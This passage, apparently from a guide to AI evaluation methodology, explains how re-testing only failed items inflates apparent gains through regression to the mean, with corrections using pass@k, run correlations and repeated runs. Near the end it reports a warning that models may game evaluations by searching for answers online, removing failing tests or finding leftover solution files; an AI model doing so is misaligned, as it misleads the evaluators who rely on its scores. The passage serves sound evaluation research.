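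The evidence is strongest for the transcript. In the later session, retries with the transcript fixed 12.2 percentage points more of the smaller model's failures than retries with only a notice that the previous attempt had failed (95% interval 4.2 to 20.0). This was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons. In the main experiment, 11 of the 71 fixes made with the transcript failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 from the plain retry. If all 14 are counted as failures, the transcript's gain over the plain retry falls from 9.4 to 5.0 points.

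Partial results from the main experiment would have supported a much more confident conclusion than the full results did. After interruptions, the researchers had complete results for 46 of the 75 tasks, and the transcript appeared to add 18.6 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.007. On the remaining 29 tasks, the share of failures fixed with the transcript was 5.9 points lower than with the plain retry. The researchers estimated that an experiment would need 106 to 210 tasks with failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7 points, whereas theirs had 52.

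## How to avoid selecting on a single failure

An evaluator who hasn't yet run the experiment can run both methods on every item, so that no item is included because it failed. If the evaluator wants to test only hard items, they can choose items that the model failed several times instead of once.

### Running every item

In a full run, chance recoveries and chance losses balance on average, so the difference between the two methods' pass rates estimates the new method's effect without correction for regression to the mean.

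The first run can serve as the baseline if the evaluator re-tests every item, but not if they re-test only the failures. The main risk is that the service changed between the two runs. Interleaving fresh runs of both methods protects against that but takes twice as many runs. The same bias can also arise in choosing which benchmark to re-test. If a team runs ten benchmarks and tries a new prompt only on the one with the most disappointing score, that score was probably unlucky and will tend to rise even if the team repeats every item.

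Testing every item takes fewer runs than a controlled re-test of the failures whenever the old method passes fewer than half the items. In the 200-item example, re-testing the 110 failures with both methods takes 220 runs, while running the new method on all 200 items and using the first run as the baseline takes 200. With a stronger model, testing every item takes more runs. In the bug-fixing experiment by Ye and colleagues, gpt-5.4 passed 81% of its first attempts, so a controlled re-test of its failures would take about 38 runs per 100 attempts, compared with 100 for a full run.

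If most items pass, the evaluator can run both methods on all the failures and a random sample of the passes. With 100 failures and 900 passes, sampling 100 passes would take 400 runs, and each sampled pass would count nine times in the estimate. The estimate would be noisier than one from running every item, because a single sampled pass that changes outcome moves the estimated total by nine.

Small benchmarks need repeats as well. Kübler and colleagues report that, as of autumn 2025, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index included ten runs of a 30-question maths test but only one run of a test with over 12,000 questions. As with re-tested failures, the evaluator should average the runs on each item before comparing methods.

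#### Four failures recovered, six passes lost

In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) tested an agent on 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA. After a baseline run, Mittal ran all 53 again using a "recovery" configuration with more planning and tool use.

| Baseline result | Passed with new configuration | Failed with new configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 29 passes | 23 | 6 |
| 24 failures | 4 | 20 |

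If Mittal had re-tested only the failures, the new configuration would have appeared to fix 4 of 24 (17%). Combining those with the baseline passes would have given 33 of 53, raising the score from 54.7% to 62.3%. The full run scored 27 of 53 (50.9%), 3.8 points below the baseline.

Chance could easily explain the four recoveries. At this baseline pass rate, the repeatability values that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA imply that a plain re-run would recover three to nine of the 24 failures. Those values come from other models and harder questions, so they are only a rough guide.

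The scores are also weak evidence for Mittal's conclusion that the extra orchestration made the agent worse. Each configuration had only one run, and a six-to-four split among ten changed items would often occur by chance (p = 0.75). The logs are better evidence against the new configuration. Recorded error traces rose from 62 to 141, and the estimated cost from $197 to $232.

#### Finding the items that a method breaks

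Running the new method on every item can reveal failures on items that the old one passed, but a single such failure doesn't show that the new method caused it. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model twice on 200 maths problems, taking one answer per problem at temperature zero. Six problems went from fail to pass and nine from pass to fail. If they had changed the prompt between runs, they could have mistakenly blamed the change for the nine new failures.

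To fix this, they sampled 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if the model usually got it right. With this measure, the same comparison showed one loss and no gains.

Running each item enough times can also reveal that a model got worse on some items even though its average score rose. Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own correct solutions and tested it on 1,163 problems chosen to be near its limits. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model now usually failed 106 problems that it had usually solved before. An unchanged model, evaluated the same number of times, typically showed about eight such reversals. The study used training rather than elicitation, but a new prompt could also improve results on some problems and worsen them on others.

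### Choosing items by repeated failure

Sometimes an evaluator cares only about items that the old method can't do, for example to find out whether a new scaffold gives a model an ability it lacked. A single failure doesn't reliably identify these items. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Two of the models, Gemini and Grok, each passed 19 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Gemini failed all eight attempts on only six tasks, and Grok on only five.

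Requiring more failures removes many of the unlucky items. An item with pass probability p fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected recovery rate on the next plain run is:

average of p(1 − p)^n ÷ average of (1 − p)^n

With n = 1, this is the recovery formula from the earlier section. The next table gives its results for the 200-item example and for a second 200-item benchmark whose pass probabilities follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. The average pass rates are similar, at 45% for the first benchmark and 43% for the second.

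| Failures required | Items selected, 200-item example | Recovered by next plain run | Items selected, Beta benchmark | Recovered by next plain run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 13.6% | 114 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 88 | 4.3% | 84 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 82 | 1.1% | 72 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 80 | 0.04% | 59 | 2.8% |

For the Beta benchmark, the recovery rate after n failures is a/(a + b + n). Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive this in *More Bang for the Buck*, while studying how to allocate a fixed number of attempts. A Beta distribution gives each value of p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Selecting items that failed n times multiplies that weight by (1 − p)^n. This gives another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, whose average is a/(a + b + n).

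The rate can fall even if no item's pass probability changes. Fertility researchers reason the same way about couples trying to conceive. In one example from *Time to Pregnancy*, the chance of conceiving in the next cycle falls from 36.4% to 30.3% after one unsuccessful cycle. Couples with a high chance are more likely to have conceived and left the group, so the share who are sterile rises from 5.0% to 7.9%.

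#### Why the decline can be slow

In the 200-item example, each further run removes half of the remaining items with a p of 0.5, so the recovery rate soon approaches zero. It falls more slowly on the Beta benchmark, which has many items with a small chance of passing. An item with a p of 0.02 fails five runs in a row about 90% of the time, and ten in a row about 82% of the time. Such items make up a growing share of what is left as items with higher values of p drop out. After many failures, n, the recovery rate is roughly a/n, so halving it takes twice as many failures.

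Real benchmarks often resemble the second case. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fitted Beta distributions to several language models' failure probabilities on difficult tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the slow, power-law decline occurs if and only if the distribution of p has a particular concentration of items near zero.

The speed depends on the benchmark and the model. Meir and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.34 for a small Llama model on short programming problems, and at 0.12 for a coding agent on real software issues. Their first-attempt pass rates were 64% and 14%, respectively. Together, these values imply that one more plain run would recover about 6% of the items that had failed five times for the Llama model, and about 2% for the coding agent.

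A few failures don't show whether an item is impossible for a model or just rarely solved. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 8% of first attempts at adding three-digit numbers in base 7, but solved 98% of the problems within 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it solved none within 32 attempts. If the model has an 8% chance of solving an addition problem on each attempt, it will fail all of its first five attempts about two thirds of the time, and the results will look the same as those for a multiplication problem.

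#### Why repeated failure still needs a fresh baseline

The evaluator has to run the old method again, as after a single failure. Every selected item has the same record, so the evaluator can't tell from the runs used for selection which items still have some chance of passing.

On the Beta benchmark, stricter selection does not reduce the false gain if the re-test allows as many attempts as the selection did and counts any pass. Suppose the evaluator selects items that failed n times, then gives each another n plain attempts. The share passed at least once is 17.6% for n = 1 and 18.6% for n = 5, and it approaches 18.8% as n grows. As n increases, the selected items have a lower chance of passing on each attempt but get more attempts, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

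Xu and colleagues found a real case of this with competition maths problems. Their model failed 25 of 60 problems in all 128 attempts at each. When they gave the same unchanged model 128 new attempts at each of the 25, it solved seven of them exactly once. Its chance of solving those seven on any one attempt was therefore tiny, but someone who had trained the model between the two runs could have claimed that it had learned to solve 28% of the problems that were previously out of reach.

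A single fresh baseline may not be enough either. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the unchanged model, the figure averaged about 18% and ranged from 0% to 36%. For a steadier baseline, the researchers pooled 11 evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. The model failed every attempt on only ten of the 60 problems. The pooling needed no extra runs because each of their training experiments had begun with an evaluation of the untrained model.

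*MATH-Beyond* (2025) selects even more strictly on failure, using problems that its base models almost never solve in 1,024 attempts. If a trained model then solves some of these within 1,024 attempts, the base model needs another 1,024 attempts for comparison.

Medical trials use repeated measurement for a similar purpose. Chen and colleagues recommend a run-in period with several pain measurements, so that fewer patients join during a temporary flare. They also warn that setting a higher minimum pain score for entry increases regression to the mean. Requiring an item to fail more than once resembles the run-in period, because each extra run has its own random variation.

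#### Fresh attempts at tasks that had failed five times

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, studied software that decides when an agent should abandon an attempt and restart. In one stage, they gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, five attempts at each of five hard issues from SymPy, an open-source mathematics library, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. The model failed all five attempts on four of the issues.

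They then made five new attempts at each of these four issues, with a limit of 60 calls. One of the 20 attempts passed, at call 17, well within the old limit. An evaluator could have wrongly reported that doubling the limit had solved a previously impossible task.

Seventeen of those 20 attempts ended early because the agent gave three invalid tool responses in a row. In Jain and Vedam's intervention, the software continued the attempt by keeping the agent's edits, discarding the conversation and starting a new one with the original issue and a summary of the changes so far.

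The test gave each of the four issues five fresh attempts with the intervention and five without, all with a 60-call limit. The agent passed one of the 20 attempts without the intervention and none of the 20 with it, and the average cost was 57% higher with the intervention. The intervention stopped attempts from ending on invalid responses, which had happened in 18 of the 20 baseline attempts, but the agent then used up its remaining calls without solving the issue.

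The comparison is fair because both sets of attempts were new, but it also shows the limits of strict selection. Counting the earlier batch, the agent passed 2 of 40 attempts without the intervention, so chance recovery was low but not zero. With only four very hard issues, the experiment could not rule out a useful benefit. Jain and Vedam's approximate interval for the intervention's effect runs from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 15.

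### What held-out items can fix

Evaluators often develop a new method on some items and test it on others. This prevents overfitting, in which the method improves on the development items for reasons that don't carry over to new ones, such as a hint in the prompt that helps with only one question. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on machine learning research problems, saves every version of an agent's code, picks the one that does best on development data and scores it on separate test data.

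Jain and Vedam used recorded attempts to calculate what would happen if the agent always restarted after a fixed number of calls. On their first seven tasks, restarting after 16 calls, a cutoff chosen on those same tasks, appeared to raise Luna's success rate by 2.3 points. When they instead chose the cutoff on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each task, restarting lowered the success rate by 7.3 points.

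Regression to the mean still affects held-out items if the evaluator chose them because they failed. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits the 110 failures in the 200-item example into two halves of 55 and tries five ineffective new prompts on the first half. Each prompt should recover about 7.5 items by chance, but the best of the five should recover about 10, or 18%. On the untouched half, that prompt should recover about 7.5, or 13.6%. The split removes the extra gain from picking the luckiest prompt, but the remaining 13.6% still comes from picking unlucky items.

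To avoid both problems, the evaluator can set aside a random sample of all the items before checking which ones failed, then run both methods on that sample. If only failures are available for testing, the evaluator needs to rerun the old method on the held-out half.

Running the full set avoids regression to the mean but doesn't prevent overfitting. If someone writes a prompt after reading the transcripts of all 110 failures and then tests it on all 200 items, the score may improve because the prompt contains hints that fit only those items.

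### Cost and purpose

The table compares the designs by applying each to the new method from the earlier control example. That method raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 on 60 items and from 0 to 0.4 on ten impossible ones. The run counts exclude the first full run and any runs used to develop the method.

| Design | Further runs | Expected extra passes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method on all 200 items, first run as baseline | 200 | 10 | Effect on the whole benchmark |
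| Both methods on all 200 items, interleaved | 400 | 10 | Effect on the whole benchmark, with protection against service changes |
| Both methods on the 110 items that failed once | 220 | 7 | Effect on items that failed one particular run |
| Both methods on the 82 items that failed five times | 540 | 4.2 | Effect on items that the old method almost never passes |
| Both methods on 100 randomly held-out items | 200 | 5 | Effect on items that played no part in development |

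The five-failure design requires the most runs because finding the 82 items takes 376, even if the evaluator stops running each item once it passes. None of the designs would reliably detect this effect with one run per method, because the expected difference is less than twice its standard error in each.

The extra passes on the 82 hardest items come almost entirely from the ten items that went from impossible to possible, which is what an evaluator looking for a new ability needs to know. But they add up to only 2.1 points on the full benchmark, less than half of the real 5-point gain, because this design leaves out nearly all of the items that the new method made more reliable.

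## How to correct a result when no control was run

A reader judging someone else's uplift claim often can't run the old method again, because the provider may have withdrawn the model or the evaluator may have kept the items private. The reader can still use the first-run score, the recovery rate and any repeated runs that others have published to estimate how many failures a plain re-run would have recovered.

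The most reliable correction is to subtract a published pass@2 for the old method from the merged score. If nobody has published one, the reader can estimate r from repeated runs and calculate the expected recovery rate, m(1 − r). Without suitable runs, they can try several values of r and report the resulting range.

### Subtracting a published pass@2

If the new method changes nothing, the expected merged score is the old method's pass@2. In the 200-item example where the new method had a real effect, the merged score was 56% and the old method's pass@2 was 52.5%. The 3.5-point difference matches the result from the control and, like that result, reflects the new method's effect only on the failed items.

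If the evaluator retried each failure up to k times, the reader can correct the result by subtracting pass@(k + 1) from the merged score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* includes ten runs of DeepSWE-preview, a coding model based on Qwen3-32B, on 500 real software issues. With one of the two scaffolds tested, the model passed 34.4% of the issues per attempt and 52.9% within five attempts (pass@5). If someone retried its failures up to four times each with a new prompt and reported a merged score of 55%, the apparent gain would be 20.6 points, but repetition alone would account for 18.5 of them.

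A reader who has the results for each item can calculate pass@2 directly. For one item, it is the share of all pairs of runs in which at least one run passed. An item that passed 3 of 10 runs has 45 pairs, and 24 of them include a pass, which gives 53.3%. Putting p = 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)² gives only 51%, and the error is larger with fewer runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) recommends counting combinations of runs whenever there are at least as many runs as attempts, so two runs per item are enough for pass@2.

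Fitting a mixture of beta distributions to the results can give estimates for more attempts than were run. With five runs on each of 3,600 graduate-level questions, this method cut the average error in estimates for 60 attempts from 13.7 points to 1.4. On a 30-question maths test, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

The published figure must come from the same model version, items, prompt, tools and budget as the first run in the claim. If any of these differ, subtracting the figure also adds or removes the effect of that difference.

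### Estimating r from repeated runs

When the published runs cover only a sample of the items, the reader can estimate r from that sample and take m from the first run the claim is based on.

For an item that passed c of T runs, c(T − c)/(T(T − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). The average over all items estimates the false gain in the merged score. Dividing that average by m(1 − m) and subtracting the result from 1 gives r.

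With two runs per item, the estimate is 0 if the runs agree and 0.5 if they disagree. This is very rough for one item, but it is right on average, so the errors largely cancel over many items.

If 30 of 200 items (15%) change outcome, the estimated false gain is half of that, or 7.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 10. At m = 45%, this interval puts r between 0.6 and 0.8. With 2,000 items and the same disagreement rate, the interval for r would narrow to about 0.67 to 0.73.

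#### A bias when there are few runs

Mustahsan and colleagues estimate lower values of r for GAIA as they include more runs. Their formula uses the variance of the items' average scores as the variance between items. With two runs, those averages still contain half of the run-to-run variance, so r comes out too high. The third column of the next table gives the estimates with that half removed.

| GAIA level and model | r from 2 runs, as reported | r from 2 runs, corrected | r from 64 runs, as reported |
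|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.706 | 0.655 | 0.662 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.428 | 0.199 | 0.304 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.629 |

Five of the six corrected figures are within about 0.01 of the 64-run result. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, which has only 26 questions and where GPT-4o passed 6.6% of its attempts. The other five are so close that the two-run figures are probably averages over many pairs of runs, since a single pair would vary more. The bias matters because an r that is too high makes the expected chance recovery too low, which overstates the new method's effect.

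#### Using the spread of whole-run scores

Some papers report only the standard deviation of the total score across runs. If items pass or fail independently of each other within a run, multiplying the square of this standard deviation by the number of items gives the average of p(1 − p). For DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation was 1.5 points on 500 items, which implies an r of about 0.50. Fitting a beta distribution to its pass@5 gives 0.62. A gap of this size isn't surprising, because the standard deviation came from ten runs, which are too few to measure it precisely.

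The independence condition can fail badly. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on maths tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on two tests, which had 30 and 40 questions. But the maximum standard deviation for 30 independent questions is 9.1 points, reached when every p is 0.5. Either the largest figures are ranges rather than standard deviations, or something shifted whole runs up or down. Using 15 points in the calculation would give a negative r, which is impossible for independent runs.

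### How much r differs between models and tasks

Some tasks give almost the same result every time. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times at temperature zero on 150 tasks that each required correctly formatted calls to software tools. Only one task changed outcome for one model, three for another and four for the third. The average correlation between runs (r) ranged from 0.961 to 0.997. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest correlation and failed about 30 tasks per run, so a plain re-run should recover about one of them.

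Results can vary much more on longer tasks and with other models. The next table combines results from the audit, Mustahsan and colleagues, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, and *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), which studies changes between model versions. FRAMES questions require information from several documents, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam. The values of r for the software issues are estimates from the published standard deviations and pass@5.

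| Task set | Model | Pass rate | r | Expected recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80% | 0.96 | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 8B | 48% | 0.96 | 2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 0.74 | 10% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 64% | 0.74 | 17% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 77% | 0.50 | 39% |
| Software issues | Devstral 2 | 64% | 0.73–0.74 | 17% |
| Software issues | DeepSWE-preview | 34% | 0.50–0.62 | 13–17% |

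Borrowing r from another model is risky, as the two FRAMES rows show. Both models answered the same 50 questions, but the expected recovery rate for GPT-5 is more than twice that for GPT-4o. Someone who used GPT-4o's r for GPT-5 would expect a recovery rate of about 20% and wrongly credit a new method with the other 19 points of GPT-5's expected recovery.

Borrowing r from a mixture of tasks is also risky. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* warns that pooling tasks with different average scores inflates the intraclass correlation. For example, if every item has a p of 0.9 on one benchmark and 0.1 on another, r is 0 within each benchmark but 0.64 for the pooled items. The pooled value predicts a recovery rate of 3.6% on the harder benchmark, when the true rate is 10%.

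Difficulty ratings from other models are not a safe substitute. A Rasch model predicts each result from the agent's overall ability and the item's overall difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek (2026) found that results on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, varied more than a Rasch model allows. Adding one parameter for the extra variation markedly improved the fit. They also found that standard approaches substantially understate uncertainty, although the ranking of agents hardly changed.

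*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, needed the same addition because repeated runs agreed with each other more than the simpler model predicted. Perhaps each agent has its own strong and weak items, in which case other agents' results are a poor guide to its p. Faults that affect several runs of an item could also explain the extra agreement.

#### Why temperature zero does not settle it

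Even if both rounds used temperature zero, r can be below 1. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of addition can depend on the batch. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the resulting difference can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. The model then continues from a different token.

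Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who say the main cause of the variation is changing server load, which determines the batch size. In a test for *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's answer to a fixed prompt changed at the 58th token when the server processed eight copies together instead of one. Batches of 32 and 128 copies produced the original answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that more precise 32-bit arithmetic removed almost all of the variation.

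Batching can also distort an estimate of r. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a server can give the same output every time a batch is repeated but a different output when the batch changes. Two full runs in the same order might therefore agree on every item, which would give an estimate of 1 for r. Re-testing only the failures would put them in different batches, and some could pass for that reason alone.

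Setting the temperature to zero may not reduce variation on long agent tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that the standard deviation of scores was never lower at temperature zero than at the recommended setting. DeepSWE-preview's pass rate on one scaffold also fell, from 31.4% at the recommended setting to 20.4% at temperature zero. Temperature zero is therefore a different elicitation method, and an r measured there shouldn't be used for a claim about another temperature.

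### Reporting a range

If m is 45% and r is between 0.6 and 0.8, a plain re-run should recover between 9% and 18% of the failures. If the new method recovered 20%, that leaves 2 to 11 percentage points to attribute to the method. In the 200-item example, this is between 2 and 12 of the 110 failures, and the estimate using the control was 7.

That range covers only the uncertainty about r. The observed recovery rate, 22 out of 110, also has a standard error of 3.8 points. Combining the two uncertainties puts the gain between about −2 and 15 points, so the result is weak evidence that the new method helped.

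A reader with no runs of the old method could take r from similar models and tasks, but the range of estimates soon becomes too wide to be useful. The r values in the table above run from 0.50 to 0.96, which puts the recovery rate expected from chance alone between 2% and 23%. An observed rate of 20% could then be almost entirely a real improvement or entirely due to chance.

Often, a more useful figure to report is the r at which chance would explain the whole result, which is 1 − (recovery rate / m), or 0.56 in the example. The reader can then judge whether the old method's r is likely to be that low.

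Ostermann and colleagues took a similar approach to three uncontrolled trials of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. The trial reports did not give the correlation between patients' first and second walking tests, so the researchers tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In one trial, 99 patients improved from 322 to 364 metres. The researchers judged a real benefit probable at the two lower correlations and most likely at the highest. In another trial, with 15 patients, they did not judge a benefit likely at any of the three correlations.

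### Drift and shared faults

All of these corrections assume that p stayed the same between the two rounds. If a provider improved its service in between, published runs from before the change don't reflect it, and any correction that uses them will include the improvement in the new method's estimated effect. The reader can at least compare the dates of the two rounds and look for a recorded model version.

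A temporary fault in the first run has a similar effect. Suppose that in the 200-item example, a server problem causes 20 of the 60 items with p = 1 to fail. The first-run score falls to 35%, and a plain re-run recovers 35 of the 130 failures, or 27%. With the usual r of about 0.7, the formula gives only 11%, so the remaining 16 points would wrongly look like an effect of the new method.

Subtracting pass@2 avoids the error in this example. The 70 first-run passes and 35 recoveries give a merged score of 52.5%, which equals the old method's normal pass@2, so the corrected gain is zero. If the fault had instead hit items with a p of 0.5, the merged score would have been below pass@2 and the correction would have understated the gain. Understating the gain is still the safer error when checking a claim of uplift.

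### Mee and Chua's test

Statisticians developed corrections for uncontrolled studies long before language models. Mee and Chua's test requires a known population mean and fits a straight line to people's second scores against their first. If regression to the mean is the only cause of change, people who first scored at the mean should score the mean again on average. The test therefore treats the line's distance above or below the mean at that point as the effect of the intervention.

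Ostermann and colleagues use the example of eight students who failed a diploma test and took a refresher course. The students' average score rose from 57.4 to 60.4, and an ordinary paired test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.043. With an assumed population mean of 75, Mee and Chua's test gave 0.16. Ostermann and colleagues tried other population means, and the lowest p-value they could get was 0.0504.

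The researchers could fit a line because the students' first scores ranged from 45 to 68. Every item in a failed set has a first score of 0, so there is no spread to estimate a slope from. If the reader supplies r as the slope, the equation predicts an average second score of m(1 − r), so the test adds nothing to the formula. The test also assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the correlation is the same at every score. Even with suitable data, it has little power when all the first scores are at one extreme.

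### Empirical Bayes and accident black spots

Road engineers face the same problem when they choose junctions for repair because of an unusually high number of crashes. The empirical Bayes method estimates a junction's normal crash rate by combining its own record with the average for similar junctions.

Suppose similar junctions average 4 crashes a year and one had 12. If the method gives the junction's own record 60% of the weight and the average 40%, its expected number of crashes is 8.8. A fall to 8 after engineers install new traffic lights would suggest that the lights prevented 0.8 crashes, not 4. The record gets more weight if the junctions' true crash rates differ a lot or if it covers more years.

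For one pass/fail run, the weight on the item's own record is r. A failed item has a record of 0, so its expected score on the next run is again m(1 − r), where m is the average. After n runs, the weight rises to nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.7 and m = 45%, an item that failed all three of its runs has an expected pass rate of about 5.6%.

Empirical Bayes is more useful than the simple formula when an evaluator re-tested only one kind of failure. If they retried only the web-search tasks, for example, the reader can use the pass rate and r for those tasks instead of those for the whole benchmark. The method assumes that the re-tested items are typical of the group that supplies the average, so it will underestimate chance recovery if the evaluator picked the most promising failures.

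### Finding out which items changed

None of these corrections shows which individual items improved, so an evaluator who wants to know that must run each item repeatedly under both methods. Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology. The index divides a change in score by the standard error that measurement noise would produce. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

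Cacioli ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on two pairs of small models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but 10.3% of items got worse while 11.0% reliably improved. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with 15.3% of items better and 12.7% worse.

Scores mostly rose on hard items and fell on easy ones. Of the 454 items that scored lowest under Llama 3, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that scored highest, 105 got worse and none improved. Much of this was almost inevitable, because a score of 0 out of 10 can't fall, and Cacioli had left out items that both versions always failed. An item at 0 therefore stayed in the analysis only if its score later rose.

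Cacioli attributes part of the pattern to regression to the mean. Llama also did worse in physics and Qwen in law, which regression alone wouldn't explain. An evaluator can avoid the built-in asymmetry by using some of the old runs to sort the items and the others as the baseline.

Single answers were a poor guide to which items had changed. Cacioli compared one temperature-zero answer from each Llama version with the repeated runs. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed items (42%). Of the 329 items they flagged as changed, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. The paper's abstract describes these 83 as 25% of the unchanged items, but they are about 5% of them. Some disagreements may reflect the difference in temperature between the single answers and the repeated runs rather than noise.

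To check for false positives, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to create an empirical null, the distribution of results to expect if the versions were equivalent. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compares 321 improvements and 270 declines with a threshold of 229. Those changes add up to 591, but elsewhere Cacioli reports only 426 changed items. The thresholds for both pairs are about what a coin toss for the direction of each changed item would produce. If Cacioli swapped all ten answers for an item together, the shuffle would reverse changes without making them smaller. It could then test whether improvements outnumbered declines, but not whether the changes were larger than noise.

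Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter test. They ran 900 items 50 times each on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. To see how many items would meet these criteria by chance, they pooled each item's 100 outcomes from two models and split them at random. In at least 95% of these shuffles, no item met both criteria.

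Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 of the 100 hard maths problems reliably improved and 15 got worse, and the average score fell by 4.1 points. The full comparison took 45,000 runs per model, far more than re-running only the failures would need.

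## What a success on a re-test shows about what the model can do

Suppose a model fails an item with the old prompt and passes it with a new one. People may use that success to support three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task at least sometimes | One genuine pass, not a guess or a grading error |
| The new method raised the pass probability | Repeated fresh runs of both methods |
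| The first failure did not come from a lack of ability | Genuine passes under a method that gives the model no extra help |

### One genuine pass shows that success is possible

A model that genuinely passes an item on a re-test can sometimes do the task, even if regression to the mean explains the improvement. If an agent fails to break into a test server and then succeeds on a second attempt, it has broken into the server, even if it was lucky. An item whose probability of passing, p, is zero never passes, so one genuine pass proves that p is above zero under the method that produced it.

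Whether a success on a re-test shows an ability depends on what "ability" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* describes the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. Hitting it was possible, but Kenny denies that the player has the ability, because he couldn't do it again. Evaluators can avoid this dispute by reporting the number of attempts and passes instead of writing that the model "can" do the task.

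For a dangerous capability, the chance of success over many attempts may be what matters. A model with a p of 0.05 has about a 10% chance of passing at least once in two runs, but a 92% chance in 50. Someone misusing the model could benefit from those odds if each attempt takes little time and money, successes are easy to recognise and failed attempts don't expose them. Searching for a flaw in a copy of some software might meet these conditions, but a task that needs months of laboratory work per attempt would not.

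*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five independent attempts. This was meant to rule out lucky one-off successes when comparing generations of models. The rule suits that purpose, but a task the model solves on 5% of attempts would meet it only about 2% of the time. An evaluator who used it to look for rare but dangerous successes would miss nearly all such tasks.

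### Guesses and faulty graders

A pass on a re-test shows that the model can do the task only if the model really did it, rather than guessing the answer. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random will pass about a quarter of the questions it first failed on a single re-test, or about 27 of 110. With three retries per question, it will pass about 64 of them at least once.

Repeating the recovered questions exposes most guesses, since a random guesser would pass the same question five times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The evaluator should shuffle the options between runs, because otherwise a model that always picks the same position would pass the same questions every time. McFadyen and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

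Models can also guess open-ended answers. In *Repair or Resample?*, one task asked for the percentage of New Year's Eves from 2014 to 2023 on which it snowed in Chicago. The web pages the agents extracted didn't contain the necessary observations. On a plain re-run, the agents answered 30.00% and acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

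The period included ten New Year's Eves, so only eleven answers were possible, and general knowledge of Chicago's weather makes some of them more likely than others. When the researchers instead asked the agents to reflect on their failed answer, or gave them a critic's instructions, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the rate. That response fit their evidence better, but it counted as a failure. To catch cases like this, a grader has to check the supporting evidence as well as the final answer.

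Retries also give a faulty grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. In the 200-item example, 80 items are impossible for the model. If the evaluator retries each of them ten times, about 15 will appear solved at least once. Requiring two passes would cut this to about one.

Requiring two passes helps only if the grader's errors are random. A test suite with a missing case will accept the same wrong program every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may also score highly by searching for the answers online, removing failing tests or finding solution files left in the test environment. More runs won't reveal these problems, so someone needs to read the transcripts of the passes.

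### Counting a success without crediting the new method

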